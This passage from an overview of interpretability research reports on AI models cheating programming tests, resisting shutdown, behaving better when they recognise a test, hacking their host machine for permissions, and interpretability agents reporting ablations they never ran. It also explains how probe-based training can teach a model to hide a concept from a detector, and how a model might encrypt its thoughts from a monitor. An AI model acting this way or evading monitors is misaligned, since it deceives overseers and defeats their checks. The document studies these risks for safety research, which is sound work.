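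The tools often produced relevant clues that the agent couldn't use. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Parnin and Orso's students had a similar difficulty with their ranked lists. Some tools also produced false clues. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

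Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same clues. They also warn that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour leaves unusually clear traces inside a model, so the games may make internal tools look better than they would on a fault that arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions whether gains in these games carry over to natural behaviours.

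### When the model's own explanation is misleading

Any comparison between internal tools and questioning a model depends on what the model's answers reveal. *Pando* (2026) controls this by using models trained to explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. It compares each internal method with one that uses only the same set of questions and answers. Without that comparison, a researcher might credit an internal tool with finding something that the answers already showed.

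Questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method when its explanations were faithful. When they were missing or misleading, most internal methods still didn't help, but gradient-based attribution did. It estimates how much each part contributes by calculating how the output would respond to a small change in that part. This second result matters more to a developer who suspects a model of scheming, because such a model would presumably give misleading explanations. It also suggests that access to the internals isn't enough unless the method isolates what determines the decision.

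### Settling a question of motive with a prompt

Some questions about a model's motives can be answered without looking inside it. If a model interferes with an attempt to shut it down during a task, it may be trying to preserve itself, or ambiguous instructions may have led it to put finishing the task first. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers separated these explanations by changing the prompt to make clear that the shutdown takes priority. The resistance should end if ambiguity caused it, but continue if the model is trying to preserve itself.

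Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives this study as an example of testing an explanation by finding a minimal change to the prompt that stops the behaviour. The reasoning is the same as in Zeller's search for the few characters that crashed a compiler. The experiment takes little effort, and anyone who can send the model a prompt can repeat it. Because it changes only the text of the prompt, it cannot create an internal state that no prompt could produce.

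The result shows that the resistance can be explained without self-preservation. It can't show that the model lacks that motive, because a model that wanted to keep running might still obey a clear order. A scheming model might also comply because it took the clearer instruction to be part of a test. To rule that out, researchers need to know whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

### Does the model recognise a test?

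Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent, according to Google DeepMind. The new model might have been better behaved or better at recognising tests, and either would have produced the same score.

A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of a test. They computed one from the difference between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model took the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8 per cent, which suggests that the good behaviour had depended on recognising the tests.

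The 8 per cent isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour. Subtracting the direction also only partly solved the problem, so some awareness of the tests may have remained. The intervention could also have had side effects, which Google DeepMind sees as a central difficulty in this kind of work. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size, a control like Jacopin's random features, would show how much of the increase comes from the disturbance alone.

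Even a clean result would not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection that the model may only be registering artificial-looking text. That objection matters less for deciding whether to trust the score, because if the model behaves worse when it no longer registers that a prompt looks artificial, its perfect score on artificial prompts isn't a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Looking inside the model showed whether its perfect score depended on recognising the test, something its behaviour had left unclear. Researchers could try to find this out from behaviour alone by writing more realistic tests, but that gets harder as models get better at spotting small signs of a test, and the developer can't be sure that a new test is realistic enough. The toxic persona feature also revealed some misalignment before the test questions did.

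Neither result required identifying a circuit or explaining how the model made its decisions. Lindsey's team used a single direction from one pair of prompts, and a sparse autoencoder didn't yield a better one.

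## Is full understanding the right aim?

Lindsey's team needed only one direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to show that a perfect safety score was unreliable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind uses this example to argue that useful work doesn't require deep understanding. The company's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely but had dropped that aim by late 2025.

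### Measuring usefulness or measuring understanding

The team now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. Researchers try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

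This approach came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team worked on for much of 2024. The researchers measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a limited number of active units. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for someone using the result. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. They still found autoencoders good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

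Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding long before they can define it. He points out that artificial general intelligence is also hard to define, yet researchers have made models much more capable by working on imperfect benchmarks. The indirect-object circuit consists of whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is awkward because his team trained new models to be readable. He thinks better metrics could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, and that researchers would learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

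The comparison with benchmarks is imperfect. A model that solves half the problems in a coding benchmark is already useful, but an explanation of half a network may be useless for ruling out scheming, which could depend on the other half. Metrics can also improve for the wrong reason, as Drori's small but unfaithful circuits show. Gao expects to find flaws like this and to replace the flawed metrics.

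Gao's metrics may reward understanding that nobody can use. Proxy tasks have a similar weakness, since they may reward tricks that stop working on later models. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks that it should lie. It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that a field can't judge its research both by how much it explains and by whether it beats other methods. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and if the results must beat methods that skip that work, only the research that beats them will survive, regardless of how much it explains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) accepts that standard and proposes judging research by the decisions and improvements it makes possible outside the field.

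A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objects that the most important discoveries would fail such a test. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years, roughly the period in which Google DeepMind wants results. That is a good reason to fund some open-ended research, but people remember Newton and Darwin because their theories succeeded, so the examples are weak evidence about the chances of any particular project. Google DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but it thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more with proxy tasks.

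### Can anyone rule out hidden structure?

A long reply to Gao's post questions whether full understanding is possible at all. The commenter considers three things that it could mean:

1. **One person can answer any question about the model.** The commenter thinks this is unattainable, because a model absorbs so much of the world's detail that nobody could hold it all in mind.
2. **The person can take as long as necessary and look up the details relevant to one question.** To be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which brings back the rest of the detail.
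3. **The person settles for good arguments that fall short of proof.** The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call this aim ambitious.

Programmers don't meet the first standard either. The developers who fixed the GCC crash didn't need to keep GCC's 338,000 lines in mind. The commenter makes the related point that a vision for debugging would look quite different from one for full understanding.

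Someone using a debugger has a specific failure to explain, so they can ignore most of the program. They can usually leave out lines that didn't run, and a fix is enough if it removes the failure for the right reason. A developer worried about scheming may have no failure to explain and no unused parts to leave out. The closest job in software is checking a program for a deliberately hidden back door. The back door may be in code that no test has run, so stepping through ordinary runs with a debugger could miss it. Gao's comparison therefore fits diagnosing observed faults better than it fits his own example of scheming.

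Nanda doubts that interpretability can ever settle the scheming case. In his interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reposted as *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says researchers will never understand so much of a model that the remainder is too small to contain deception. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises his view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious vision of interpretability. Nanda doesn't think anything else can provide a guarantee either, and he doesn't want the field to shrink.

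Researchers may not need to understand the remainder if they can bound its effect. The compact proofs did this for about half of the permutation networks, which were very small. In a large model, the possible errors would add up across many layers and could easily become too large for a proof to guarantee anything.

Sampling gives a cheaper limit. Suppose researchers replace every activation that their explanation calls irrelevant with one from another input, and the behaviour stays the same in all of *N* random trials. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of exceptions is then below

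$$1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 3,000 trials without an exception, the upper limit on the exception rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that answers a million requests a day would still produce 1,000 exceptions daily. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the trials, so a model that schemes only after a rare sign that nobody is watching could pass. ARC's estimates of rare events are meant to address this gap, but so far they work mainly on networks with random weights. Researchers can therefore put a limit on how often something outside the explanation affects typical behaviour on familiar inputs, but they can't yet do so for the rare behaviour that worries people most.

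Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether there might be a good explanation for each kind of input but none that covers them all. This wouldn't stop researchers from diagnosing a particular fault, but to rule out scheming, they would also have to show that their separate explanations together cover every input.

### How much certainty does each use need?

In a companion to its first post, Google DeepMind says interpretability is good at producing insights but weak on completeness and precision, so the team looks for uses that don't need a high-confidence explanation. In its main example, a model introduces a security hole into important monitoring code. Developers need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because scheming would justify raising the alarm, while confusion might need only an ordinary fix. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration",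 since it concerns one explanation of one event.

Different uses need very different amounts of evidence:

| Use | Evidence that would be enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting what to investigate | A clue that is sometimes right | Researchers can check it in other ways |
| Monitoring a model for signs of trouble | Known rates of missed cases and false alarms | A slower check can follow each alarm |
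| Explaining one incident | An experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results | The claim covers only that incident |
| Predicting when a safety method will fail | A causal explanation that has already predicted failures on new inputs | The method has to work in untested conditions |
| Declaring a model free of scheming | A limit on what the unexplained parts can do on any input | One missed mechanism could make the claim false |

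Partial understanding can be enough for the first three uses. Monitoring a model with probes takes particularly little extra compute because probes mostly reuse calculations the model does anyway. The fourth use is one of Gao's main reasons for wanting full understanding, and the bracket-counting circuit is a small example of it. No existing method comes close to supporting the fifth use for a large model.

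Explaining an incident may be harder than the table suggests if the model was confused. One clear piece of evidence could show that a model was scheming, but evidence of confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction, doesn't rule out another motive. Clearing the model completely therefore brings back the problem of hidden structure.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching activations or circuits to beliefs and intentions are too fragile, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. This is a fair warning against treating a feature labelled "deception" as proof of a motive. But starting from behaviour doesn't help much when two rival explanations predict the same behaviour.

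Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes a position between the two programmes. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise. He points to GPT-4o's extreme flattery of users in 2025. As far as the public knows, OpenAI detected, diagnosed and fixed it without analysing circuits or activations. The case shows that developers can repair an obvious fault without interpretability, though a fault that the model conceals would be a harder test.

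*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks how partial methods could change the overall outlook for AI safety, when ambitious ones might guarantee, for example, that a model reports its beliefs honestly. Google DeepMind answers that interpretability can fill gaps in other safety methods, even if it doesn't solve the problem alone. A guarantee would be worth much more, but only if researchers can obtain one.

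### Does a partial signal teach a model to hide?

Another comment on Gao's post gives a reason partial methods might stop working. Many of these methods find a signal that accompanies bad behaviour and then try to reduce that signal. Training a model to reduce it also rewards changes that hide the behaviour from the detector. The commenter thinks this limits how useful such methods can be, and that real understanding would let developers correct the cause instead.

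*The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability from September 2026, illustrates the problem with a model that has three neurons. A probe finds that the activations (0.8, 0, 0.35) represent cats, and the developers penalise the model for using that direction. The penalty might be

$$\text{training loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\,(w \cdot h)^2$$

where *h* is the activations, *w* is the probe's direction and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Thinking about cats still helps the model predict text about cats, so training can move the concept to a direction at right angles to *w*, where the penalty is zero. Even three neurons leave two such dimensions, and a large model has thousands. The probe then finds nothing, although the model uses the concept as before.

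The same overview reports a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did this. Blocking them made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise and avoid risky actions. Developers who blocked the features just because they were active during the hacking would have made the behaviour worse. One short experiment was enough to show this, and nobody needed to understand the whole model.

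Understanding what causes a behaviour could let developers change the training data that produced it, without training against the detector. A full explanation might also be harder to evade than a probe, but this is less certain. If developers trained a model until its explanation looked harmless, they would be training against the explanation too. They could then repeat Gao's test of replacing the model's activations with ones predicted from the explanation. If the mechanism had moved somewhere the explanation didn't cover, the replacement should change the model's behaviour. A probe alone doesn't allow this check. However, the check requires an explanation that passed the test before this training, and no large model has one.

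According to another comment, a model might encrypt its thoughts, in which case a monitor could not read them. But the model would have to decode those thoughts somewhere to act on them. A complete explanation would include that decoding step, so full understanding would have a clear advantage in this case.

Pragmatic researchers can reduce the risk by keeping a detector out of training. The commenter who raised the problem accepts that using a detector to compare training methods is safer than training on it directly, though developers who keep changing the method until the detector stops firing may still select a model that evades it. Google DeepMind also says that enough training pressure will break any method that uses a model's internals to influence what it learns. It is most hopeful about methods that need only modest pressure, because they steer a model towards one of two solutions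 it could have learned anyway.

### New optimism in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped popularise the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he had once left interpretability research, pessimistic about its future. He now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

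Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as an arbitrary mixture, but Cammarata says it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He says other neurons start responding to related patterns as they learn. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

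In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he counted each neuron's two poles separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent aren't yet understood. According to *I Can See Everything*, which quotes the essay at length, he also suggests that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. Each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword.

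If he is right, the need to examine the whole model is less of an obstacle. The hidden-structure objection would remain, because even 2 per cent of a million neurons is 20,000, and the circuit that closes strings has only 12 nodes. Knowing each neuron's main job also doesn't explain how the neurons work together. And a label that allows for offshoots may be flexible enough to fit almost anything a neuron does. Gao's substitution test would check this, and short automatic labels failed a similar test in Pythia.

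An audit of this size depends on AI systems doing much of the reading. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says agents can already run interpretability experiments, but checking and trusting their results has become the bottleneck. Some agents reported ablations they hadn't run, as their code showed.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and its technical companion paper had not appeared by 21 October, when IBTimes UK reported on the essay. Some OpenAI employees described the essay as a historic moment. Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. A post quoted in *I Can See Everything* lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine.
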